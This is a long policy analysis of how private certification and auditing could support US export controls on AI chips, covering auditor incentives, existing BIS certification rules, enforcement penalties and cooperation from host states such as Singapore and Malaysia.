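An association of chip designers, server makers and cloud firms could therefore adopt much of this without a new law. But if competing companies agree on one fee for all auditors, they may breach competition law, which generally stops competitors from fixing prices. The association's members would also still profit from chip sales, so they might appoint lenient people to run the pool. Two safeguards would be to separate those who set the standard from those who accredit auditors, as the Forest Stewardship Council does, and to put outsiders on the board.

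### When a bribe is worth more than the business

The rules for assigning, paying and re-checking auditors reduce the profit from lying but may not eliminate it. Deterring an auditor from lying, like deterring a trader from smuggling, depends on making the expected loss exceed the gain.

The threat of losing accreditation may not stop an auditor from taking a bribe. Suppose a specialist firm audits a million chips for US$2.5 million a year and keeps a fifth of that as profit. Losing its accreditation for five years would cost it US$2.5 million in profit. A smuggler who bought 1,000 chips at US$50,000 each and sold them for one and a half times the price would make US$25 million before other costs. The smuggler could offer the auditor US$5 million for a clean report and still keep most of the gain. Even if the auditor were certain to be exposed, the bribe would be worth twice the profit it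 lost.

Higher fees would help keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in Gujarat may have been more honest partly because the new fee gave them more to lose. If the firm's fee doubled and its costs stayed the same, it would stand to lose US$15 million, and owners would pay another US$2.50 per chip per year. The firm would then have reason to refuse the US$5 million if the chance of exposure were more than a third, though a smuggler with US$25 million could still offer more.

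A large inspection company is harder to bribe because a scandal would put the rest of its business at risk. This is a reason to prefer SGS to a start-up, or to make start-ups leave a large deposit. But a smuggler can instead bribe the inspector, whose salary is a tiny fraction of the sums involved and who may be planning to leave the job anyway. Sending two inspectors from different firms would make this harder, and the random draw forces the smuggler to make the offer at short notice to a stranger who might report it.

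The stakes are therefore the main reason to doubt that Gujarat's results would carry over. An audit there sold for a few hundred dollars, and the researchers specified no penalty for bad work in the first year. Small changes in incentives were enough because lying had not been very profitable. With chips, deterring false reports probably depends partly on the threat of prison for the person who signs them. An association can't make that threat, though it can sue an auditor for breach of contract or give its evidence to the police. Knowingly filing a false report with BIS is a crime, because BIS is a US agency, but prosecutors may struggle to reach an auditor who lives abroad.

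The third premise, that assessors report what they find, therefore looks achievable under private rules for routine violations. An auditor that the client can't choose or pay has little reason to skip a visit or overlook poor records to keep the client's business. Honest reporting of a large, deliberate diversion backed by a bribe depends more on criminal law.

### Would assignment spoil the market?

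Grunewald wants auditors to compete so that they develop cheaper and better ways to detect diversion. Auditors assigned at random for a fixed fee don't have to compete for clients, and with guaranteed work they may have little reason to develop new methods.

If importers choose their auditors, the auditors compete to please them. The pool's managers could choose instead and reward what the scheme needs, either by giving more sites to auditors whose reports are confirmed by re-checks or by letting auditors keep part of the money they save with a new method. The auditor for any particular data centre would still be drawn at random. This keeps some competition, but it makes the pool's managers powerful, and a bad decision by them would affect every auditor at once.

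According to NYU's commentary, audits that follow the same script everywhere can miss diversion because a few bad actors account for most of it, so auditors should focus on the riskiest parties. Smugglers can also learn the script. The arithmetic on site size supports targeting too, since visits allocated in proportion to chip counts mostly go to the companies with the least need to smuggle. An auditor could spend more time on new companies, small sites and buyers with no obvious use for the hardware. But some visits should remain random, because a smuggler who knows the risk criteria can set up a company that does not meet them. Random visits also let auditors estimate how much diversion the targeted ones miss.

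BIS might also supervise auditors badly. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi 2026) describes a 2026 finding by the Commerce Department's inspector general that officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. Overseeing ten audit firms should be easier than overseeing thousands of data centres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform where auditors would upload their photographs, inventory records and reports, and they expect software to automate much of the document review. Software could detect when an auditor reuses a photograph, but someone at BIS would still have to act on it.

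Gujarat shows what can happen when nobody acts on audit reports. The regulator there thought the old audits too unreliable to use, so it gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator was not following them up, and lost. By then, plants were paying for reports that hardly anyone read, and auditors had little reason to make them accurate. A chip scheme could avoid this by making some consequences automatic. If an auditor reported missing chips and a re-check confirmed it, the data centre's certificate could lapse on the public register the same day, and suppliers could stop their shipments before BIS had started reviewing the case.

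## Certification already written into export rules

Several BIS rules already make a sale depend on what a private party certifies, although BIS has not accredited anyone to audit AI chips. Some of these rules rely on the buyer's own statement, and others use a packager, a laboratory or a published list of approved firms.

| Programme | What someone certifies | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
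|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 guidance | Buyers name the end user and end use; data centres confirm that they can run the chips | The seller | Recommended |
| Foundries and packagers | Foundries and packagers attest that a chip is below the limits | BIS vets designers and packagers | In force, with fewer routes since November |
| H200-class chips for China | Exporters certify supply, volume, users and security; a laboratory certifies performance | The laboratory and BIS | In force |
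| Validated data centres | Operators describe their owners, customers and security | BIS and other agencies | Repealed |
| Approved firms in the United Arab Emirates | BIS lists firms that need no licence | BIS; sellers consult the list | In force |
| American companies in five countries | Sellers report each shipment and the recipient's parent company | BIS | In force since 19 November |

### Statements that sellers collect

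In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to guard against diversion by having new customers certify in writing who would use the chips and for what, and by asking data centres to confirm that they have the power, cooling and space to run them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a policy statement issued with this advice. Under that statement, it is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use if a seller supplies chips to a cloud provider that trains models for a Chinese company. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List.

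These certificates are only declarations, and their main value to a seller is in helping it argue that it did not know about a diversion. They do not excuse ignoring a red flag. A buyer who lies to a seller to get a shipment can break US law even without writing to BIS. In the Lui case, prosecutors charged the man who allegedly supplied false papers, and the account of the case describes the manufacturers that relied on them as the ones he deceived.

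A data centre's statement about its capacity is more useful than a statement of purpose, because the seller can test it. Running 10,000 H100s takes roughly 13 megawatts, so the seller can ask to see the electricity contract. A seller who followed the May 2025 advice would have had to ask the Bangkok start-up in the Super Micro case where it planned to put its servers.

### Foundries and packagers

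A foundry may not know what a customer's finished chip can do. BIS (2025) explained why this was a problem when it tightened its foundry rules in January 2025. Designers who want to supply forbidden buyers can understate a chip's performance. Contracts may stop the foundry from studying the design files, and performance is hard to work out from them anyway. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a designer could order a piece of silicon with slightly fewer transistors and hire another company to package it into something more powerful.

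In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo reportedly turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager ships a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The January 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

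- The designer was on BIS's list of approved designers, or met the conditions for a temporary "authorised" status.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list attested to the same thing.

A government committee decides which designers and packagers to approve, and BIS publishes their names in its regulations. A foundry in Taiwan can therefore look up a customer much as it would on a private scheme's public register. To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must not have a parent company in a restricted country. It must also give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes on to BIS. These reports are quarterly, according to the US law firm ArentFox Schiff.

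Authorised status was meant to be temporary, covering designers while they sought approval. They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. After that date, only designers that have applied for approval can be authorised, for up to 180 days after applying. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, an honest designer could lose its status while it waits.

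People in the factory can verify the transistor count, which isn't true of most of what certificates in this trade cover. The foundry knows which process it used, and the foundry and packager can together establish the number of transistors. The packager also risks a lot of lawful business by signing a false count, though the designer is still its customer.

In November 2026, however, BIS closed both transistor-count routes for many designers. According to National Law Review, the change affects designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, a restricted country, certain other countries of concern, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. BIS also began to require a licence for controlled chips, whatever their destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

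Suppose a company headquartered in Singapore designs a car processor with 20 billion transistors. Before the change, its foundry could package the chip, attest to its transistor count and ship it. That attestation no longer helps, so the company needs BIS's approval. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, who cannot qualify as authorised because of where they are headquartered.

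The United States closed a "fast track" for AI chips to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. The article also reports fears that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, which had used the fast track for foreign designers' orders.

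For the designers it trusts least, BIS has therefore replaced a check on the chip with a check on the company. This addresses the risk that a shell company might attest truthfully about a chip and then misuse it. But finding a hidden owner is harder than counting transistors, and the new arrangement depends on BIS's committee being better at finding one than a foundry would be. It is hard to judge how well either check has worked, because foundries rarely announce the customers they turn away.

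### Testing chips bound for China

The January 2026 rule on chips for China is the only one of these programmes that requires an independent private assessor for every shipment. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 (TPP of about 15,800) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900) both qualify.

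An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The Chinese buyer describes its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and physical security. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass the weights (learned numerical values) of models trained on them to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

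Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory tests a sample of the chips and certifies their performance. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter cannot pick which chips are tested. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake, beyond its fee, in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the deal.

BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", though it does not accredit laboratories in advance. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. This gives BIS the main power of an accreditor without having to vet each applicant. The exporter still picks the laboratory, as the polluting plants in Gujarat picked their auditors, and the rule does not require anyone to repeat the tests. That matters less here than in Gujarat,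 because BIS could buy the same model of chip and test it.

The laboratory also checks something NVIDIA has little reason to lie about, because its customers test the chips too and a secret upgrade would be hard to hide from them. The more likely violation is that a buyer in China lets a military laboratory use the chips a year after they arrive, and the evidence against that is the buyer's own description of its procedures. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but findings by the Commerce Department's inspector general give some reason to doubt that it will. An exporter that lies to BIS risks the usual penalties, but if the buyer lies, the exporter can say it passed on what it was told, and BIS can do little to the buyer except refuse it more chips.

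A cap on export volume limits the damage a false statement can do. An exporter's sales of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, measured in TPP since the chip first went on sale there. If American customers had bought 600,000 H200s, NVIDIA could apply to export up to 300,000. Those 300,000 chips would have as much computing power as all the alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list. Each chip model has its own cap, which rises with every further US sale. BIS would need the exporter's records to check its US sales figure, because domestic sales do not generate export filings.

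BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 extra licence applications a year, but few chips seem to have been sold under it at first. NVIDIA told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for customers in China, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily follow what has happened since. Even a full count of shipments would not show how accurate the buyers' statements were.

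### Data centres that the government vetted

The Biden administration opened BIS's validated end-user programme to data centres in the autumn of 2024. Applicants had to give US officials details of their owners, customers and security, and accept visits. Approved operators could receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment. The government decided which operators to approve, and private firms did the daily work of screening customers and counting chips.

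In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, made this fairly modest programme part of a worldwide system. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy chips with few restrictions, arms-embargoed countries could not buy them, and the dozens of countries in between each had a quota.

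It also split validated end-user status into two types. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explain that American and certain allied companies could become universal validated end users, able to build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could become national validated end users, authorised only for specified locations. Both types would have had to meet security conditions. BIS also limited where universal users could put their computing power and how many chips national users could receive.

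Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that national status would have given a single operator in one of the middle countries access to more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for the entire country. Without it, the operator would have competed with every other importer for the national quota. In return for the status, applicants would have had to overhaul their compliance programmes and reconsider their business with arms-embargoed countries.

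A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the customer had to sign a certification, which had to reach BIS within 30 days of the shipment. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 chips would have exceeded the annual limit, but two such companies could have split the order and each signed a certification.

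None of this was tried. Companies were due to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the country groups, the small-order exception and the validated status for data centres. National Law Review notes that the older validated end-user programme for other goods survives. The Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence on whether valuable certificates would have made operators police their customers. It does show that a certification scheme can fail before it starts if the governments and companies it covers see it as rationing.

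A government that issues certificates can also withdraw them for reasons unrelated to compliance, as a related decision shows. Several foreign chipmakers had validated status for their factories in China, which let them import most American equipment without licences. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the status and gave them 120 days to obtain licences, as BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records. BIS did not accuse them of breaking the conditions, but called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license the factories' existing operations but would not allow them to expand or upgrade. Operators have to allow for the risk of losing a certificate this way when deciding whether to spend money on compliance.

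### Approved firms in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone from private assurances to a government list in a little over two years. In April 2024 Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and the two signed a binding agreement on security, export compliance and customer checks after consulting the US and UAE governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its commitments.

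This was a real private sanction, and unlike a US fine, it did not have to be enforced through the UAE's courts. But Microsoft was G42's supplier, partner and shareholder, so a public finding against G42 would have reduced the value of Microsoft's investment. Microsoft also still needed US export licences for the chips it sent to the UAE.

G42's own tracking programme followed in February 2026. No independent assessor has publicly confirmed that it works, but BIS relaxed the US licensing rules on 10 July. It moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries and allowed the UAE government and approved companies to receive AI chips without a licence.

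Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved companies. Eight are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. The other two, G42 and its cloud business Core42, are from the UAE, and BIS approved them in advance for 270 days. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). By then they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval like anyone else.

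A seller has to confirm that the recipient and all end users are on the list for the kind of goods it is shipping. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) also advises sellers to continue their ordinary checks of end use and restricted parties. If the recipient passes the chips to an unlisted company, the exemption no longer applies. Checking the public list takes minutes, which is an advantage over asking every seller to investigate G42 for itself.

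Getting onto the list is less straightforward. BIS is supposed to consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, as well as US security and foreign policy. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "newly-established, but undefined". A private certifier could at least tell rejected applicants which standard they had failed.

BIS gave three reasons for the change: the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States (including support for the US-Israeli strikes on Iran), and its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the UAE is the only member of its new group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules. BIS's announcement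 mentions no audit of G42 or Core42. Officials may have nonpublic information that justifies the approval, but as a certificate, other traders learn from it mainly that the US government trusts these firms.

The November 2026 rule left this arrangement in place. Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, which BIS presumes it will grant, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The separate control on data centres that serve restricted-country companies also applies in the UAE.

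### American companies in the five diversion-risk countries

BIS reviews applications for its new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil case by case, considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This is a mild version of certifying countries instead of companies, since Malaysia's record can make it harder for an honest Malaysian data centre to get chips.

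For American companies and their subsidiaries, a monthly report replaces the licence. National Law Review lists what the seller must file by the first business day of the following month: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The first reports were due on 1 December, so it is too early to know how accurate they are.

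The reports could give BIS a list of what each site should contain, which it has often lacked. Combined with licence records, they should cover most new lawful shipments to the five countries. But the required contents listed by National Law Review do not include serial numbers. A report could tell an inspector that a building in Johor should contain 500 servers, but not which 500, so a dishonest owner could borrow some to pass an inspection. The reports also describe a sale and do not track the chips afterwards. NVIDIA and the server makers could fill the first gap themselves by adding serial numbers to the records they keep for each report.

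The exemption treats an American headquarters as a kind of certificate, and several of the smuggling cases give reason to doubt that certificate. Lui's company and ALX Solutions were both Californian, as is Super Micro. The Americans in those cases were selling chips abroad, whereas the exemption depends on who receives them. However, a trader like Lui could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and name it as the recipient. If the paperwork listed the subsidiary as the end user, the shipment would require a report but no licence.

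The better argument for the exemption is that US authorities can act against an American parent company without another government's help. A false report is therefore riskier for Microsoft, and somewhat riskier for a small Californian trader, than for a reseller in Jakarta. This argument holds only as long as the parent has assets or people in the United States, and a newly registered holding company might have neither.

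### What BIS has charged for violations

BIS has not announced a penalty for a false certificate under any of the newer programmes. Its recent settlements over other exports give some idea of what a company could expect:

| Company | Value of the unlawful exports | BIS penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (2026) | About US$126 million | About US$252 million | 2.0 |
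| Cadence Design Systems (2025) | US$45.3 million | US$95 million | 2.1 |
| Robert Bosch (2026) | US$72.4 million | US$36.2 million | 0.5 |

Cadence, a Californian company, makes the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List. They sold to it under another name, Central South CAD Center. A check of that name against the Entity List would have found nothing, but some of the equipment was on the university's campus, where a visitor could have seen it. Cadence froze the account more than three years after its first unlawful shipment, and then agreed to transfer the contracts to another company with links to the university. The sales took place between 2015 and 2020, and the penalty came in July 2025. (Cadence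 also agreed to forfeit US$45 million in a parallel criminal case.)

Bosch, the German engineering company, sold sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence for four years. It reported the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation, which probably explains much of the difference in the penalties. The goods were also less sensitive, since the sensors go into products such as smartphones. So a company that discovers a problem and thinks BIS might find out anyway can expect to save a lot of money by reporting it. An auditor who is likely to uncover the problem would make the decision to report easier.

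Applied Materials' settlement requires it to carry out audits and send BIS annual certifications about them. BIS has thus imposed on a company it caught roughly what a certification scheme would require of every member from the start. But the certifications go to BIS rather than a public register, so suppliers and customers cannot use them to decide whether to trade with the company.

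## What only a state can supply

The fifth premise is that no government has to do anything specifically for a certification scheme. At least three governments could matter. Suppose NVIDIA designs a chip in California, a company in Johor installs it, and a customer in Shenzhen rents it. The United States is the home state of the chip designer, Malaysia the host state of the data centre, and China the restricted user's state. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chip, is in effect a second home state. The home state wants companies to obey its restriction, the user's state wants the restriction to fail, and the host state wants investment and good relations with both.

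The table removes the state from each function in turn.

| Function | What a contract can do instead | What is then missing | State that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | An association writes one and puts it in sales contracts | Little | None needed |
| Accrediting auditors | A private body approves them | Little | None needed |
| Compelling records | Members open their books or lose their certificates | Records of firms that leave or never joined | Home and host |
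| Customs data | Members hand over their own declarations | Everyone else's declarations | Home and host |
| Entry to foreign sites | The data centre admits auditors | Permission to work in the country | Host |
| Punishing fraud | The scheme expels members, keeps deposits and sues | Prison | Wherever the culprit is |
| Seizing goods | Suppliers lease chips and reclaim them | Power to stop a shipment | Home and host |
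| Sharing customer data, refusing a buyer together | A neutral body holds the data, and each firm decides alone | Protection from competition law | Home, and every other large market |

### Standards and accreditation

An association could copy BIS's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP into its sales contracts. It could also improve on BIS's text, for example by clarifying whether a data centre must add up the access of all its Chinese customers. Private bodies already accredit auditors in many industries and accept one another's decisions across borders.

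The content of the standard is harder to separate from a government. Buyers of certified timber in many countries can agree that forests matter, but a list of forbidden customers made up largely of Chinese companies is American foreign policy. A data centre operator in Malaysia would accept that list because NVIDIA insisted on it, and NVIDIA, which has lobbied to sell more chips to China, would be unlikely to have written it without US law.

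### Records and customs data

A contract can sometimes give access to records that a government cannot obtain, because a company can agree to open its books anywhere, while a court order usually applies only in the country that issued it. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possibly false declarations about servers. They believed that the American company Super Micro was involved in the transactions and asked for its cooperation. They received very little, according to Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that Singapore had also asked the US government for information and that "not all of it was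 forthcoming".

A certification scheme could have required every server maker to answer such requests. But a company with something to hide can leave the scheme, and then only a government can compel it to answer.

Customs data is split among governments. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he wants a list of NVIDIA's customers from Washington, so that customs officers can record the equipment and notice if it leaves. Malaysia presumably has import declarations for the servers, but customs codes do not separate an AI server from an ordinary one. The US government has filings only for goods that leave the United States. NVIDIA and the server makers could give Malaysia most of the list if their contracts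 allowed them to name customers, but it would omit anyone who bought through a reseller that kept its buyers secret.

### Punishing fraud and recovering chips

A scheme can fine its members through arbitration. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so the scheme can also collect fines from companies abroad. The convention is a treaty, but it covers every kind of trade and has no inspectors. The scheme still can't collect a fine from a shell company, because a shell company has no assets.

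Stopping a shipment normally takes a customs officer. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a review by Congress's auditors, lists seizures at the point of export among the ways other US departments help BIS. Leasing would be the nearest private substitute. If a server maker leased its machines, a Malaysian customer who shipped them to China would be disposing of someone else's property, and Malaysian police could act on that without enforcing an American rule. But leasing would tie up a lot of the supplier's money, and recovering a server from Shenzhen would require help from a Chinese court.

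A seller can cut off a customer faster than a government can blacklist it. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List on 23 November 2026. But the listing binds everyone who handles goods under US jurisdiction, while NVIDIA's decision bound only NVIDIA.

### Refusing a buyer together

Competitors who agree not to deal with someone risk breaking competition law. In 1961, the US Supreme Court considered a case involving something close to certification. Radiant Burners, a heater manufacturer, complained that a gas industry association had denied its product a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used the product. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Twenty years earlier, it had ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members boycotted shops that sold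 copies of their work, and had called the guild "an extra-governmental agency".

Courts have since become more tolerant of associations that have a good reason for their rules and apply them fairly. Refusing a sale that the law already forbids is also fairly safe, because there is no lawful competition to restrict. The legal risk is greatest when an association goes beyond what the state requires and its members refuse a buyer that could lawfully have the chips, perhaps because an auditor suspects a hidden owner.

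A government can remove some of this risk. Under the US Defense Production Act, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the government have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A similar agreement could let chip sellers pool their customer lists and act together when a company loses its certificate. Since 2001, US law has also protected banks from liability when they tell each other about suspected money laundering.

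These protections do not bind foreign courts or regulators. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a cartel. China has even more reason to act, because its own users are the ones restricted. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken the anti-monopoly law. The case concerned conditions China had attached to NVIDIA's purchase of the network company Mellanox, including continued supply to Chinese customers on fair terms. A private scheme whose members depend on sales in China would have trouble resisting such pressure without government support.

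### When the host state is hostile

Even if a data centre agrees to inspections, only a state can grant the inspectors visas and allow them to send their findings abroad legally. In 2020, two firms of the kind that might audit AI chips, Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, were among five organisations that said they would no longer carry out labour audits in Xinjiang, China, where official restrictions made independent work impractical. In 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees.

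A hostile government can obstruct inspections without openly refusing them. It can delay a visit until the dummy servers are ready, warn the operator which building the inspectors will choose, or vouch for false records. The chance of detection then falls towards zero, no matter how many visits the auditor makes.

A certifier could treat any site it cannot inspect freely as uncertified. US customs does something similar with goods from Xinjiang, which it has presumed since 2022 to involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Withholding certification would stop the site's next order of chips but would do nothing about the chips it already had.

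The home state can also penalize foreign companies whose governments obstruct checks. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a warning list, and that after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. China then allowed a number of checks, and in December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the warning list. This gives some support to the view that governments will allow inspections to keep their companies' market access. A treaty would not necessarily have secured more access, since North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009.

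### Singapore's cooperation

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it offers to help American officials do their own checks. Its law on strategic goods follows multilateral arrangements, and Singapore has no legal duty to apply another country's unilateral restrictions, according to a minister quoted in CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Singapore arranged for BIS to visit Megaspeed in June 2025 and examine goods and documents, and that Wong repeated the offer of help the day after BIS announced its November 2026 restrictions.

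Visits to Singapore are of limited use because most of the chips sold through Singapore go straight from the factory to other places. The country accounted for about 22% of NVIDIA's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were used there. Singapore can, however, provide evidence about the companies that buy and resell the chips, including their invoices, bank accounts and managers.

Even a police investigation may not be enough to punish anyone. In February 2026, after investigating for a year, the police concluded that they had too little evidence against Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed itself continues.

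### Malaysia's new rules

Malaysia has gone further on paper. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) gives the legal basis as a catch-all power over unlisted goods, which requires traders who know of or suspect misuse to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that the directive concerns chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction. Shipping a server to a Chinese shopping site may break US law without clearly fitting that description.

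The permit covers chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so it does not apply to a Chinese customer who rents them there. On 12 November 2026, Johari said he could not see which law would let him investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, if it had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But six days later, Malaysia was investigating the unit. Johari said "We cannot simply accuse" and still wanted shipping documents before acting against anyone for re-exporting chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

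Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose how many US-controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, and that a data-centre bill should reach parliament in 2027. An analyst told the newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers. Some operators provide only the building and power, and may not know who the end users are. Malaysia will probably not have the law in place by BIS's 17 February deadline for existing data centres.

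Electricity figures are a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that NVIDIA rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that actual consumption varies with the workload. Seven megawatts could therefore power 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. Johari has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials will visit sites. He has offered to tell the United States which sites hold particular chips, but without serial numbers or visits, Malaysia would mostly be passing on what operators had declared.

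Malaysia also has a lot to lose from scrutinising data centres too closely, because they made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. It has little reason to protect smugglers, though, since chips that leave the country bring it little benefit, and Johari has said he wants them to stay. Malaysia's interests diverge more sharply from those of the United States on renting to Chinese customers.

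### What BIS has to work with

BIS could fill some of these gaps if it had enough staff abroad. According to Grunewald, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. At his suggested inspection rate, its roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year would be enough for about 1.8 million AI chips if BIS checked nothing else.

BIS has poorly managed the checks it does make. In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS was not doing enough to enforce its controls on exports to China and Hong Kong. The auditors had examined whether BIS made its post-shipment visits on time and pursued the violations it found. Salehi notes that these visits cover less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, so a neglected visit matters. BIS accepted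 the auditors' recommendations, which include having supervisors follow each check until it is closed and making sure that bad results lead to investigations. In May, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) had found that BIS also needed to strengthen its end-use checks for Russia and Belarus.

BIS is trying to grow. Its enforcement arm had grown by 76 positions to 247 by mid-2025, and the agency asked Congress for US$132 million more for 2026, partly to hire almost 200 agents and 18 export control officers (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025). At a July 2026 hearing on the 2027 budget, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the agency was focused on the "crown jewels" of the American economy (Torres, *Export Controls Are Entering a New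 Era*, 2026). New officers would help, but they would still need Malaysia's permission to enter a data centre in Johor. Private auditors could take over many of the site visits, but the inspector general's findings suggest that BIS might not follow up on their reports.

### The rule on affiliates

A state can also switch off a rule that it is able to enforce. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed companies, even if BIS had never heard of it. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of an affiliate owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, which the rule covers because the stakes are added together. The rule would have answered the complaint that registering a new company takes days and listing it takes years.

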